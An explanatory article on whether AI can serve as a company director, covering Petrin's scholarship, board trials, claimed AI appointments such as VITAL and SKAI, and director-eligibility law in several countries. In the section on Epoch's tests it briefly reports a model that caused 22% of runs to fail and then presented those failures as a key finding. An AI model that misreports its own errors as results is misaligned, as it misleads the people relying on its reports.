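# Martin Petrin on whether an AI can be a company director

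## Petrin's question: could an AI do a director's work, and may it hold the office?

Martin Petrin, a corporate law scholar, holds a chair in corporate governance at Western University in Canada and earlier taught at University College London. He argues that artificial intelligence (AI) will probably become able to run companies, and has tried to work out how company law would change if it did.

Petrin has made the case in two main texts. The first, *Corporate Management in the Age of AI*, appeared in the *Columbia Business Law Review* in 2019. As a thought experiment, he supposes that AI can manage a business and asks what would happen to boards, managers' liability and the purposes that companies pursue. He summarised the reasoning that April in a blog post, *Corporate Management in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The second, *The Impact of AI and New Technologies on Corporate Governance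 and Regulation*, began as a lecture in Singapore in August 2023 and appeared in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies* in 2024. Its first half restates the 2019 argument and updates it for ChatGPT and similar systems.

### Companies, boards and directors

A company is a legal person, which means it can hold rights and duties in its own name. It can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A human being is a natural person (some statutes say "individual"). Lawmakers grant legal personhood because it is useful, and a company does not need a mind to receive it. Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, argues that the law could give AI the same status. At present, the law treats an AI system as a thing that a company owns or pays to use, not as either kind of person.

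People must act for a company because it cannot act on its own. Its shareholders usually elect a board of directors, who are legally responsible for the company's management. In a large company, the directors approve the strategy, monitor the results and appoint executives to run the business from day to day. Monitoring matters because executives handle other people's money and may serve themselves. Economists call the resulting losses, together with the cost of preventing them, agency costs. Bana and Julka (2026) point out in *The rise of AI board members*, written for the International Bar Association, that boards are not especially well placed to prevent these losses because directors get most of their information from the executives they oversee.

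Directors owe the company fiduciary duties. The duty of loyalty requires them to act for the company's benefit and to keep their own interests out of its decisions. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and to work with reasonable skill and attention. A director may take advice and delegate tasks, but Bana and Julka stress that the duties stay with the director. If a director breaches them, the company can sue, and in many countries shareholders can sue on its behalf.

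### Capability and eligibility

Even if an AI is capable of doing a director's work, it may not be legally eligible to hold the office. Although a lazy and ill-informed person can lawfully sit on a board, a system that outperformed every human director in the country could still lack the legal standing to join one.

Petrin writes almost entirely about whether an AI could do a director's work and what would follow if it could, and says little about whether it may hold the office. His 2024 article opens with press reports of AI in management, including a Hong Kong investment firm's 2014 claim that it had put a system named VITAL on its board. Petrin warns that such reports are often overstated, because in most jurisdictions nobody could lawfully appoint a non-human director. He cites an article by the American scholar Stephen Bainbridge for this, with reference to the United States, Australia,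 Canada and New Zealand. He says that the criteria for board membership, and whether they should exclude non-humans, "are not the focus of this article".

He returns to the point when he describes a future "fused board", in which a single AI system replaces the board's many members. He writes that the rule that directors must be natural persons is "largely incompatible" with that future and will "presumably in due course" push policymakers into reform. He offers little argument for this forecast. His work is therefore more useful on how AI management might affect companies than on who may be a director today. In August 2026, Bana and Julka gave the same general answer as Petrin to the second question, that most jurisdictions still require directors to be natural persons.

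His claim about what an AI could do also covers more than directors. He uses "corporate management" to mean both the board and the executives below it, and the two groups spend their time quite differently.

### Administrative work and judgment work

Petrin lists what directors and managers do, sorts the tasks by the skill they need, and compares each kind with what AI can do. He distinguishes administrative work, which covers routine matters such as scheduling, allocating resources and reporting, from judgment work, which needs creative, analytical, strategic or interpersonal skill. He takes the distinction from a 2016 article in the *Harvard Business Review* by Vegard Kolbjørnsrud, Richard Amico and Robert Thomas, who drew on a survey by the consulting firm Accenture of managers in 14 countries and 17 industries. Those managers, all below board level, spent 53% of their time on administrative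 coordination and control. Problem solving and collaboration took 30%, strategy and innovation 10%, and relations with other people 7%.

For directors, Petrin uses a survey by another consultancy, McKinsey. The survey has no category for judgment, so he assumes in a footnote how much of the work involves it. He counts all work on strategy, organisation and relations with shareholders and other stakeholders as judgment work, and at least half of everything else. The last column below applies those assumptions to the shares he quotes, treating "at least half" as exactly half.

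| Directors' task | Share of time | Part assumed to be judgment | Judgment work, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 27% | all | 27 |
| Performance management | 20% | half | 10 |
| Organisation, culture and talent | 13% | all | 13 |
| Investments and mergers | 12% | half | 6 |
| Governance and compliance | 10% | half | 5 |
| Risk management | 9% | half | 4.5 |
| Relational tasks | 9% | all | 9 |
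| Total | 100% | | 74.5 |

The sum comes to 74.5%, but Petrin reports approximately 72%. Rounding does not explain the difference. If *F* is the combined share of the three tasks that count in full, the total is *F* + (100 − *F*)/2, or 50 + *F*/2. Here *F* is 49, and rounding in three figures can shift it by at most 1.5 points, which shifts the total by at most 0.75. For the total to be 72%, *F* would have to be 44. Perhaps he worked from a more detailed breakdown than the one he prints. A mistake here would not affect his argument, which depends only on the claim that judgment takes up over 70% of a board's work.

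The total depends much more on the assumption of one half. It would be 49% if none of the four mixed tasks involved judgment, and 100% if they involved nothing else. The McKinsey shares give no basis for choosing between these figures. They also measure hours, which are a poor guide to a decision's importance, since a decision as important as choosing a chief executive may take a board a few meetings in ten years.

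Still, the broad contrast is believable. Petrin thinks AI can already do, or soon will do, over half of what managers do but only about a fifth of what boards do, which suggests that it would take over managers' work before directors' work. Anyone who wants to show that AI could replace directors has to show that it can exercise judgment.

### Sceptics and believers

Petrin divides commentators on that point into two camps. "Sceptics" hold that AI will assist human judgment and perhaps copy parts of it, but that people will remain irreplaceable. He counts Kolbjørnsrud and his co-authors as sceptics, although they expected AI to end administrative management. "Believers" hold that machines can reproduce human judgment and act on it without supervision. He places in this camp the company lawyer Florian Möslein, who wrote in 2018 that AI would probably soon be able to replace directors as well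 as support them, and Richard and Daniel Susskind, who expect machines to displace human professionals in general.

Petrin leans towards the believers. In the 2019 post, he explained that he finds it harder to believe that humans will always be superior in some areas than to imagine machines that beat them at everything. This is quite a strong argument against the claim that machines will never do so, since a sceptic has to name an ability that no future machine will acquire. It doesn't establish when such machines might arrive. For that, he relied on unnamed AI experts, who thought highly advanced machine intelligence could arrive in 20 to 30 years.

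A second reason, given in the abstract of the Columbia article, is that AI already generates and suggests expert decisions, and the step from there to making them is not insurmountable. That seems technically right, since a system that can rank five takeover targets needs no further skill to pick the first. But someone else has a chance to catch an adviser's mistakes before they do harm, so an error rate that is tolerable in advice may be ruinous in a system that acts alone.

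By 2024 Petrin could also cite early experiments with ChatGPT. The business strategy specialists Christian Stadler and Martin Reeves had asked it for disruptive ideas for a large European transport company. Its suggestions included a personalised planning app and a luggage delivery service, and its list was close to one that human executives had produced in a workshop. They still concluded that experienced strategists would remain necessary. In a second study, from the University of Montana, GPT-4's answers to a standard test of creative thinking scored in the top 1% for both originality and number of ideas. Both experiments tested generating ideas, which is the easier part of strategy. A board mostly has to choose among proposals and deal with the consequences. Petrin concedes that the course of AI development is uncertain, and he asks readers to accept the believers' view only as an assumption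 while he works out what management by AI would mean for corporate governance.

### An AI board against six human ones

*Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* (Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues, November 2025) reported a more direct test by researchers at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton. Six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots considered the same business case. The AI board was a multi-agent simulation, in which several copies of a language model each played a part and exchanged messages. According to INSEAD's abstract, the agents followed standard board protocols and kept track of the discussion through a structured memory.

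The fullest public account of the procedure is in Stern (2026), *Aye, robot*, a column for the magazine of the UK's Institute of Directors. Every board had the same agenda and a two-hour meeting, which the researchers transcribed. The human boards then assessed themselves, and independent human experts and AI assessors judged all seven boards. They used eight criteria: decision quality, ease of implementation, collective learning, participation by directors, use of facts, fairness of the process, depth of exploration, and the chair's performance.

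The AI board did better in almost every respect. Both sets of assessors found that the humans "hesitated and circled around options without landing on a clear strategy". The humans also made little use of the papers they received beforehand, while the AI agents quoted figures from them and reconciled discrepancies as they went. The assessors marked the AI board down on the "informal, interpersonal and cultural aspects of governance", such as building trust.

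This is evidence for those who believe an AI could do a director's work, and it concerns the kind of work where Petrin thought the outcome most open. But the evidence is limited. The exercise tested one AI board on one case, so nobody can tell how far the result would vary with another model or problem. The case came as a pack of documents, which favours a system that reads everything at once, so part of the gap reflects preparation rather than judgment. Several of the headings reward orderly procedure, and the researchers had built the AI board to be orderly. Real directors also have to find out what management has left out of the pack. The exercise ended with the meeting, so no one learned whether the AI board's decisions would have worked.

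The researchers are closer to the sceptics. They conclude that AI boards will not replace human ones, and recommend using AI boards to rehearse discussions and expose blind spots. Valery Yakubovich told Stern that he could not see when anyone would be sure that AI would act without major or obvious mistakes, and that a single mistake can escalate exponentially.

Other trials have arrived at a similar division of labour. Cambridge Judge Business School described a business simulation with 344 participants, run from February to July 2024, in which AI performed impressively, but the conclusion was that it could not take on a chief executive's full responsibility. Stadler and Reeves, the strategists Petrin had cited, later spent a year bringing AI into one company's executive meetings. In *When AI Gets a Board Seat*, they found that it was valuable to the team because it differed from the humans.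 Bana and Julka describe what appears to be the same project, at the Austrian company Giesswein, where AI helped most by interrupting settled habits of thought and slowing decisions down. This depended on executives being willing to question what it produced.

### Models at real work, and the 20 to 30 years

No comparable trial has used the strongest models of late 2026 as a board, so the best evidence comes from other professional work. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has been testing whether models can do its staff's jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, while Epoch could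 safely hand a task over only at 100%.

The failures are more relevant to judgment than the average is. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A director who mistook a fault in the company's accounting for information about its customers would make the same sort of error, and it might be some time before anyone noticed.

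Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's index of general AI capability.

These results describe a research group's work, which differs from a board's. But they suggest that AI's performance still drops off roughly at the line Petrin drew between administration and judgment seven years earlier.

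However, the range of work AI can do is growing quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. The best system scored 2.5% when the index launched, and Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for the later model Fable 5. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, noted that Fable 5.2 then set a record on Epoch's index of general capability, above what the earlier trend predicted. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the business scholar Ethan Mollick has called that model "almost" artificial general intelligence, or a "jagged" form of it, meaning that it is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others.

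Counted from 2019, the experts' forecast of 20 to 30 years gives a date between 2039 and 2049, which now looks late, if anything. Models failed at the job of one Epoch researcher, Anson Ho, in an earlier trial, but he expects them to manage at least some of his tasks by the end of this decade. The forecast is harder to judge for boards, because "highly advanced machine intelligence" is a vague standard, and a system with uneven abilities could meet it and still be a poor director. None of these tests put an AI in sole charge of a real company and tracked how the company did.

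## VITAL and later claims that an AI joined a board

Several organisations have announced that they gave an AI a place on their board or among their executives. The best-known announcement came on 13 May 2014, when Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, said it had appointed a program called VITAL (Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences) to its board. Petrin reports the firm's claims that VITAL had a director's full rights, including a vote, that it worked mainly on investment decisions, and that it had already approved several.

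### What VITAL did

Programmers at Aging Analytics, a company registered in Bristol, England, wrote VITAL, and Deep Knowledge Ventures used it under licence. The firm invested in biotechnology, where many young companies fail, and its managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, wanted to avoid the likely failures. VITAL assessed the risks of an investment on about 50 parameters using fuzzy logic, a method that allows a statement to be partly true. A rule in such a system might be that a company with weak patents and little cash is a high risk. The program calculates how far "weak" and "little" apply to the company in question.

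Andrew Garazha, a senior analyst at Aging Analytics, said that VITAL was not machine learning, although people often describe it that way. Machine learning programs find patterns in a large number of past cases, and VITAL would have needed data on investment rounds, intellectual property and clinical trial outcomes, which companies generally keep private. Garazha also said that the project aimed to reach autonomous investment decisions through successive releases, which suggests that the 2014 version could not make them.

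VITAL supported the firm's investments in at least two companies. Insilico Medicine develops computer methods to help find drugs in ageing research, and Pathway Pharmaceuticals used an algorithm to choose and assess cancer treatments. "Supported" is vague, because it could mean that a score changed the partners' minds or that it confirmed what they already meant to do.

### The doubts, and what Kaminskiy said in 2017

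The announcement drew scepticism within days. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, told the BBC that it was "a little bit of publicity hype". Jason Koebler, a journalist at *Vice*, found no evidence that VITAL could do more than any other firm's analysis software. Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, objected that directors have to discuss things with each other and VITAL could not hold a conversation. He thought it more likely to give the human directors something to talk about.

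In 2017 Kaminskiy told the *Nikkei*, a Japanese newspaper, that VITAL was a board observer with no voting rights. An observer attends meetings but does not hold the legal office of director. His statement contradicts the 2014 announcement, which made news because it said VITAL had a vote. The firm may have taken the vote away, but it seems more likely that VITAL never had one in any legal sense. The human directors could have agreed to invest only when VITAL's score was favourable, but that would still have been their own decision, and they could have dropped the practice at any meeting.

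*Fortune* reported in 2019 that the firm no longer used VITAL. Aging Analytics, the Bristol company behind it, had dissolved two years earlier.

### Why VITAL could not be a director in Hong Kong

Hong Kong's Companies Ordinance normally requires a director to be a natural person. It makes an exception for private companies outside any group that includes a listed company. Such a company may have another company as a director, known as a corporate director, as long as at least one of its directors is human.

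A small venture capital firm might well qualify for the exception, but it would not have allowed VITAL to be a director. The exception covers a "body corporate", an organisation that has become a legal person through incorporation. VITAL was a licensed program that nobody had incorporated. Deep Knowledge Ventures could have set up a company to run the software and put that company on its board. The company would then have been the director, and if it was formed in Hong Kong, it would itself have needed a human director.

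Simon Sharwood of *The Register*, a technology news site, pointed out the natural-person rule less than a week after the announcement. He compared VITAL's seat to the Roman senate seat that the emperor Caligula's horse supposedly had, and doubted that the firm could buy VITAL the liability insurance that companies commonly buy for directors.

The rule affects who is responsible for a bad decision. In the French journal *Multitudes*, Ariel Kyrou imagined VITAL persuading the board to fund a company that claims to research diseases of old age but is really raising money for terrorists. Kyrou asked whether to blame the firm, the suppliers of the data or the software's creators. Under company law, the first question would be whether the human directors are liable, because they made the investment and owed the company a duty of care in making it.

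### How the story travelled

VITAL became a standard example anyway. The historian Yuval Noah Harari used it in *Homo Deus* to illustrate how algorithms may take over decisions from people. Florian Möslein, whom Petrin counts among the believers in AI management, wrote in 2018 that VITAL "has widely been acknowledged" as the world's first AI company director. But he also explained that it could not be a director under Hong Kong law and that the other directors treated it as an observer, so quoting only the first remark misrepresents his view of VITAL's legal position. In the same year, the Chinese legal scholar Lin Shaowei treated it as an open question whether VITAL was a voting director or an observer, although Kaminskiy had answered that question in 2017.

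Petrin is more careful than most, and presents the appointment only as the firm's claim. His source is the firm's 2014 press release. He notes that the appointment was legally doubtful, but does not mention that Kaminskiy, the firm's managing partner, had since contradicted the claim. The omission doesn't damage Petrin's larger argument, which does not depend on VITAL.

### Einstein, Alicia T and the ChatGPT chief executives

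Petrin's other examples are easier to assess by asking whether the AI held a legal office or only had a title or a role in meetings. A company can give anything a title without giving it the powers and duties that the law attaches to an office.

Einstein, an AI system at the Californian software company Salesforce, held no formal office, but the chief executive regularly included it in his weekly meetings with management. Once, its forecast that an executive would miss targets contradicted an employee's presentation. The executive was unhappy, but the chief executive said the forecast had helped to identify the problem and fix it quickly. This is a sensible use of forecasting software, and a printed copy of the forecast would have worked just as well.

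In 2016 the Finnish software company Tieto announced that a system named Alicia T had become a full member of the management team of a new business unit. Team members could ask it questions in ordinary language. Such a team is an internal body below the company's board, and membership does not make anyone a director.

Two organisations called ChatGPT their chief executive in 2023. CS India, a youth organisation, said it expected the chatbot to oversee daily operations, steer growth and analyse market trends. The entrepreneur João Ferrão dos Santos gave ChatGPT a budget of $1,000, plus one hour of human work a day, and told it to create the most profitable company it could. ChatGPT proposed an online shop called AIsthetic Apparel that would sell sustainable clothing designed with AI, and recommended raising venture capital.

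Dos Santos's experiment came closer to management than VITAL did, because ChatGPT chose the business. But he had launched the company and set the budget, and ChatGPT depended on a person to carry out its plans. A chief executive does not have to be a director, so even a valid appointment to that role would not have put ChatGPT on a board.

### Aiden Insight, an observer from the start

International Holding Company, an investment group listed in Abu Dhabi, chose a more accurate label in 2024. It created the position of "Board Observer" for Aiden Insight, a system developed by the Abu Dhabi technology company G42. In *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, the Kazakh lawyer Ospanov (2025) quotes the announcement and explains that the system follows the directors' discussion as it happens, identifies the main themes, and offers data and recommendations.

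Aiden Insight therefore has a role in meetings but no legal office, and its owner has not suggested otherwise. Kaminskiy eventually described VITAL as having roughly the same status, though VITAL could not follow a discussion.

### SKAI: an AI with the paperwork of a director

SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) is harder to classify. Samruk-Kazyna is Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, a holding company that controls the national railway and many of the country's largest energy and mining businesses. The government is its only shareholder, and Smolina (2026), in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*, reports that the prime minister chairs its board.

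On 2 October 2025 the fund presented SKAI to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev at a technology forum in Astana. In its launch statement, *First in the Region* (2025), Samruk-Kazyna called SKAI a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors" with voting rights. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and analyses regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and other records. The international press reported SKAI's voting rights, and Marabai (2025) opened *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine* with them. Fergana News, which covers Central Asia, asked whether the appointment was a publicity stunt.

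Even if SKAI's appointment was a stunt, it was carried out thoroughly. According to Ospanov, the government elected SKAI by a formal decision, and the fund notified the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) that it had a new independent director. KASE's own notices also count SKAI as a member. *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025) reported six directors after a change on 25 September, the day before SKAI joined. Another human director joined in December, and *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025) reported a total of eight, which is correct only if SKAI was the seventh. After another change in spring 2026, *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) again reported that the board "consists of eight people", one of whom was SKAI.

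Kazakh law does not seem to allow this. Under Article 54(1) of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On joint stock companies* (2003), as Ospanov quotes it, "a member of the board of directors may only be a natural person". The law applies to Samruk-Kazyna unless the separate statute on the fund provides otherwise.

When an association of minority shareholders questioned the appointment, the fund relied on Article 8(1) of that separate statute, which says that the board consists of a chairperson and members whom the sole shareholder elects. Ospanov replies that this provision specifies who chooses the directors but not who is eligible. If it did replace the general rule, the government could presumably elect a company to the board too, which Kazakhstan's ordinary company law does not permit. The fund's own reporting also weakens its defence. *Board of Directors*, a chapter of Samruk-Kazyna's sustainability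 report for 2025, says that the fund's criteria for selecting directors follow the joint stock companies law.

Kazakhstan passed a law on AI soon after the appointment. PwC's *The President signed the Law "On Artificial Intelligence"* (2025) dates its signing to 17 November 2025 and its entry into force to 18 January 2026. The text from the lower house of parliament, Mazhilis' *Об искусственном интеллекте* (2025), defines AI as a functional capability to imitate human cognitive functions. A capability is not a natural person, so the definition does not help the fund's case. Ospanov, writing a month after the law was signed, still held that AI lacked legal personality.

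SKAI has therefore gone through the steps by which a person becomes a director, but the better reading of the law is that it is a director in name only. Ospanov stops short of calling the appointment unlawful and focuses on whether someone could challenge the board's decisions because SKAI took part. Under Article 58, a shareholder can do so if a decision broke the rules and harmed the shareholder's or the company's interests. So can a director who was absent or voted against it. The fund's only shareholder is the government that elected SKAI, so a challenge seems more likely to come from a dissenting director.

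The procedure offers several grounds for a legal challenge. A director may not delegate the job, yet people have to upload SKAI's documents and set up its part in each meeting. When directors vote by post or message, somebody would have to sign SKAI's ballot, and it is unclear whether that ballot counts towards the minimum number needed for a valid vote. The board decides on large borrowings and on buying or selling major stakes in other companies, and Ospanov advises investors to get a written promise of compensation in case a court annuls such a decision.

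SKAI's vote itself would rarely change a result. If all seven human directors voted and a simple majority decided, SKAI could affect the result only when the humans split four to three, by turning the narrow majority into a tie. With any wider split, a court could strike out SKAI's vote without changing the outcome.

### What SKAI has done on the board

SKAI first took part in a meeting on 17 October 2025. According to the government's account, Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI presented a report on purchases from domestic manufacturers. These had risen by 75% to 721 billion tenge in the first nine months of the year, under 7,227 contracts with 497 producers. For the same months of 2024, the account gives 414 contracts with 516 producers, which may be a mistake in the write-up, since it leaves fewer contracts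 than producers. The account describes no vote by SKAI, and a board would normally expect the fund's staff to present procurement figures.

The digitalisation appendix of Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* says that SKAI had taken part in six board meetings since its launch. It calls SKAI a "new tool" for better governance but does not record how SKAI voted. It also uses the name for a planned assistant covering seven areas of the fund's work, including procurement, finance and investments. The fund seems to regard its digital director as one use of a wider software project.

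It is hard to defend calling SKAI "independent". Kazakh law defines an independent director as someone with no affiliation to the company and no subordination to its officials. SKAI runs on a supercomputer that belongs to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's portfolio companies, and it learned from the fund's own files. An independent director is supposed to check the executives, but the executives' organisation supplies SKAI's information and controls the machine it runs on. The fund may have noticed this problem, because its sustainability report counts four independent directors, all human, and lists SKAI only as a member of the board.

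Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* page still included SKAI in August 2026. On 11 November the authorities detained the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. Zhakupov had called SKAI's appointment a "quantum leap". On 1 December Tokayev alleged widespread corruption in the fund, dating back to earlier managements. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that Tokayev also criticised ineffective boards of directors and gave the government a month to propose reforms. It would be unfair to treat the alleged corruption as a failure of SKAI without knowing what happened, when, and whether the records SKAI could read showed any sign of it.

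## Who may be a director under UK, US and other company laws

Petrin discusses the legal bar in one sentence, where he writes that most jurisdictions would not allow a "non-human entity" as a director. His source, Bainbridge's article *Corporate Directors in the United Kingdom* (2017), is about a different subject, whether one company should be able to sit on another's board.

The difference matters because "non-human entity" covers both companies, which are legal persons, and AI systems, which are not. Several countries let companies sit on boards, including the United Kingdom, the country in Bainbridge's title, but those countries have no way to admit an AI. Petrin's sentence is therefore more reliable about AI than his source alone shows, and less reliable about companies.

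### The UK requires one human director

Under section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006, Part 10*, "A company must have at least one director who is a natural person." Before that Act, UK law did not restrict the use of companies as directors. According to the Act's official explanatory note, once a company has its human director, "any legal person" can be another.

So section 155 allows a second director that is not human. An AI cannot be that director, because it is not a legal person of any kind. It cannot owe the company a duty, and the company could not sue it for breaking one.

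In *Robots in the Boardroom*, the company lawyer Florian Möslein notes that section 155 stops a non-human system from taking exclusive control of a UK company. But the section does not require a majority of directors to be human. On a board of one human and two corporate directors, the two companies could outvote the human every time without breaking section 155. The section ensures that at least one human owes a director's duties, but not that a human makes the board's decisions.

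### The UK's ban on corporate directors is still not in force

Parliament voted in 2015 to go further, with a ban in section 156A on anyone becoming a director "unless the person is a natural person". An appointment that breaks the ban would be void, and the company and any officers at fault would commit an offence. Section 156B lets ministers make exceptions. Under section 156C, existing corporate directors outside those exceptions would lose office a year after the ban takes effect.

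According to a note on the government's legislation website, all three sections took effect on 4 March 2024 only "for specified purposes", probably so that ministers could prepare the exceptions. Bainbridge records that the government had planned to remove existing corporate directors by October 2017, but postponed the ban indefinitely in September 2016. The latest official timetable, Companies House's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* (August 2026), still gives no starting date. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reviewed the timetable the following month and called the timing "unclear" in *Companies House reform* (2026). As of late 2026, a UK company can still have a corporate director as long as it also has a human one.

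Ministers wanted the ban because they worried that people were hiding behind corporate directors, not because of any concern about machines. The Serious Fraud Office estimated that such directors featured in a quarter of its investigations, although few companies used them. Bainbridge accepts the concern but thinks better disclosure would address it.

Companies House, which keeps the UK's register of companies, has published the terms on which it expects to allow some corporate directors once the ban begins. Only a UK entity with legal personality would qualify, and all its directors would have to be humans who have verified their identity.

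Those terms would close a gap that could matter for AI. Section 155 already requires a corporate director registered in the UK to have a human director of its own, but it does not apply to overseas companies. In principle, a foreign entity with no human managers, such as one of the algorithmic entities Petrin discusses, could sit on a UK board today as long as the board also had a human director. The planned terms would exclude such an entity both because it is overseas and because it has no human directors.

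### Directors now have to prove who they are

Since 18 November 2025, an individual has had to verify their identity before becoming a director of a UK company. They can do this through the government's online login service or an authorised firm, such as an accountant's or solicitor's. Existing directors had to verify theirs when their company's next annual statement fell due, over the following 12 months. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that about 90% of live companies have complied. Enforcement has already led to fines, prosecutions and disqualifications.

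An AI has no legal identity to verify, so a company could not register one as an individual director even if Companies House did not realise it was an AI. Corporate directors do not yet have to go through identity checks. Companies House has said only that their checks "will commence later", and Mishcon de Reya expects that each corporate director will have to put forward a human officer.

### US states require every director to be human

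US companies are formed under state law, and Bainbridge found that every state allows only natural persons to be directors. Many of the largest companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 141(b) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires a board of one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". Section 164 of the *California Code, Corporations Code* (FindLaw) defines "directors" as "natural persons" named in the company's articles or chosen by its electors.

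Many other states base their statutes on the Model Business Corporation Act, a template drafted by a committee of the American Bar Association. It uses the word "individual" for a director and defines it as a natural person. Massachusetts follows the template's numbering, and section 8.03 in the Massachusetts General Court's *Number and election of directors* requires a board of "1 or more individuals".

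Under any of these wordings, a second director must meet the same test as the first. Legal personality would not make an AI eligible either, since companies have it and the states still exclude them. This restriction applies only to corporations. Bainbridge points out that a company may be the general partner that runs a limited partnership, or the manager of a limited liability company (LLC), a more flexible business form.

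The rules for officers, the executives whom the board appoints, are looser in some states. Delaware's section 142 lets a company have whatever officers its bylaws or board provide for, and refers to an officer only as a "person". Möslein reads California's statute the same way, but notes that the Model Act requires officers to be individuals. He concludes that where a statute requires only a "person", a company could be an officer if a human represented it. A Delaware board could perhaps appoint a management company as chief executive and let it use an AI for most of the work, but the board could not appoint the AI itself, which is neither a human nor a legal person.

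Delaware requires every director to be human, but section 141(a) may allow a corporation to have no directors. Under that section, the board manages the corporation unless the certificate of incorporation, its founding document, provides otherwise, in which case the board's powers go to "such person or persons" as the certificate names. This phrase omits the word "natural". Petrin reports another scholar's view that a Delaware corporation can do without a board if it designates a legal entity to manage it.

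### Other countries

Most other major systems, like the American one, require directors to be natural persons. In Australia, section 201B of the Corporations Act 2001 allows only individuals aged 18 or over to be directors. Section 145 of Singapore's Companies Act requires directors to be natural persons who are at least 18 and have full legal capacity. Section 149 of India's Companies Act 2013 requires a board to consist of individuals. In Canada, section 105 of the federal statute disqualifies anyone under 18 and any person who is not an individual.

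South Africa's wording is slightly different. Section 69 of its Companies Act 2008 makes a "juristic person", meaning a company or similar body, ineligible. An AI is not a juristic person, but that does not make it eligible, because the section only divides persons into eligible and ineligible ones, and an AI is not yet a legal person. If South Africa did give AI systems legal personality, they would probably become juristic persons and the exclusion would immediately apply to them.

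For German private limited companies, Möslein cites section 6(2) of the governing statute, which allows only natural persons to be managing directors. For stock corporations, he cites section 93(3) of the Stock Corporation Act (*Aktiengesetz*). This seems to be a mistake, because section 93 covers directors' duty of care and liability. The rule he describes is in section 76(3), which limits the management board to natural persons with full legal capacity. Section 100(1) sets the same limit for the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers.

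Companies have challenged restrictions of this kind as interfering with their constitutional right to practise a trade or profession. Möslein reports that the Constitutional Court upheld a similar provision in 2016, but he declines to predict how it would rule on company directors. A successful challenge would help only companies, since an AI has no right to practise a profession.

France is more permissive. Under article L225-20 of its Commercial Code, a legal person may be a director of a *société anonyme*, the form that large French companies usually take. The legal person must name a permanent representative, who has the same obligations and civil and criminal liability as a director in their own right. Liechtenstein also allows legal entities on boards, according to Möslein. Neither country's rule covers something that is not a natural or legal person.

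### Three barriers, and what removing each would do

Three different things keep an AI off a board, and they do not all operate everywhere.

The natural person rule prevents anything that is not human, including a company, from being a director. In Delaware, Germany and India it applies to every director, but a UK board needs only one human director. Repealing the rule in Delaware would allow companies to be directors, but not AI systems.

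The lack of legal personality is a barrier even in France and the UK, where the law is otherwise open to non-human directors. It is also the barrier people are most likely to overlook, because they tend to read "legal entities may be directors" as "machines may be directors". If Parliament made AI systems legal persons and changed nothing else, one could apparently serve on a UK board alongside a human director, but the same change in Delaware would not make an AI system eligible.

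Some duties and formalities also presuppose a human being. UK directors must be at least 16. An EU directive requires the directors of banks to be "of sufficiently good repute" and to have enough knowledge, skills and experience. Möslein thinks a machine might acquire the knowledge and skills but would struggle to meet the reputation requirement. Section 309 of the *California Corporations Code* requires directors to take the care that "an ordinarily prudent person in a like position" would.

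The formalities look like the easiest of these to change. Lawmakers have already adapted company registers and filing rules to corporate directors, which have no date of birth or passport. The duties are harder to change, because they rely on a director who can be loyal or disloyal and has something to lose.

### The same AI proposed in three ways

A company that wants a particular AI system on its board could propose the system as its only director or as an additional one. It could also set up a second company that uses the AI and make that company a corporate director.

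| Proposal | UK | Delaware | France (*société anonyme*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI as sole director | No: the company needs a human director | No: every director must be a natural person | No: the board needs at least three members, and the AI is not a person |
| The AI beside human directors | No: any legal person could take the seat, but the AI is not one | No: every director must be a natural person | No: a company could take the seat, but the AI has no legal personality |
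| A company that uses the AI, as corporate director | Yes for now, beside a human director | No: a company is not a natural person | Yes, if the company names a permanent representative |

In both cells marked "yes", the director is the second company and not the AI, as with the company that could have run VITAL. If the second company is registered in the UK, the same person could fill the human seat on both boards. The AI's output becomes a vote only because people have arranged for the company to follow it, and they can end the arrangement. In France, the permanent representative is personally liable for how the company votes, and so has a strong reason to read the AI's answer before passing it on.

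Möslein is more optimistic about this route. He suggests that some countries' company structures could provide legal "housing" for an AI, and that with the right structure "robots may therefore indeed be appointed" as true legal directors. His reasoning supports a narrower conclusion, that a company housing a robot may be appointed. He adds that no robot was known to be a director in the legal sense when he wrote. The only serious candidate since then is SKAI, whose appointment in Kazakhstan is doubtful.

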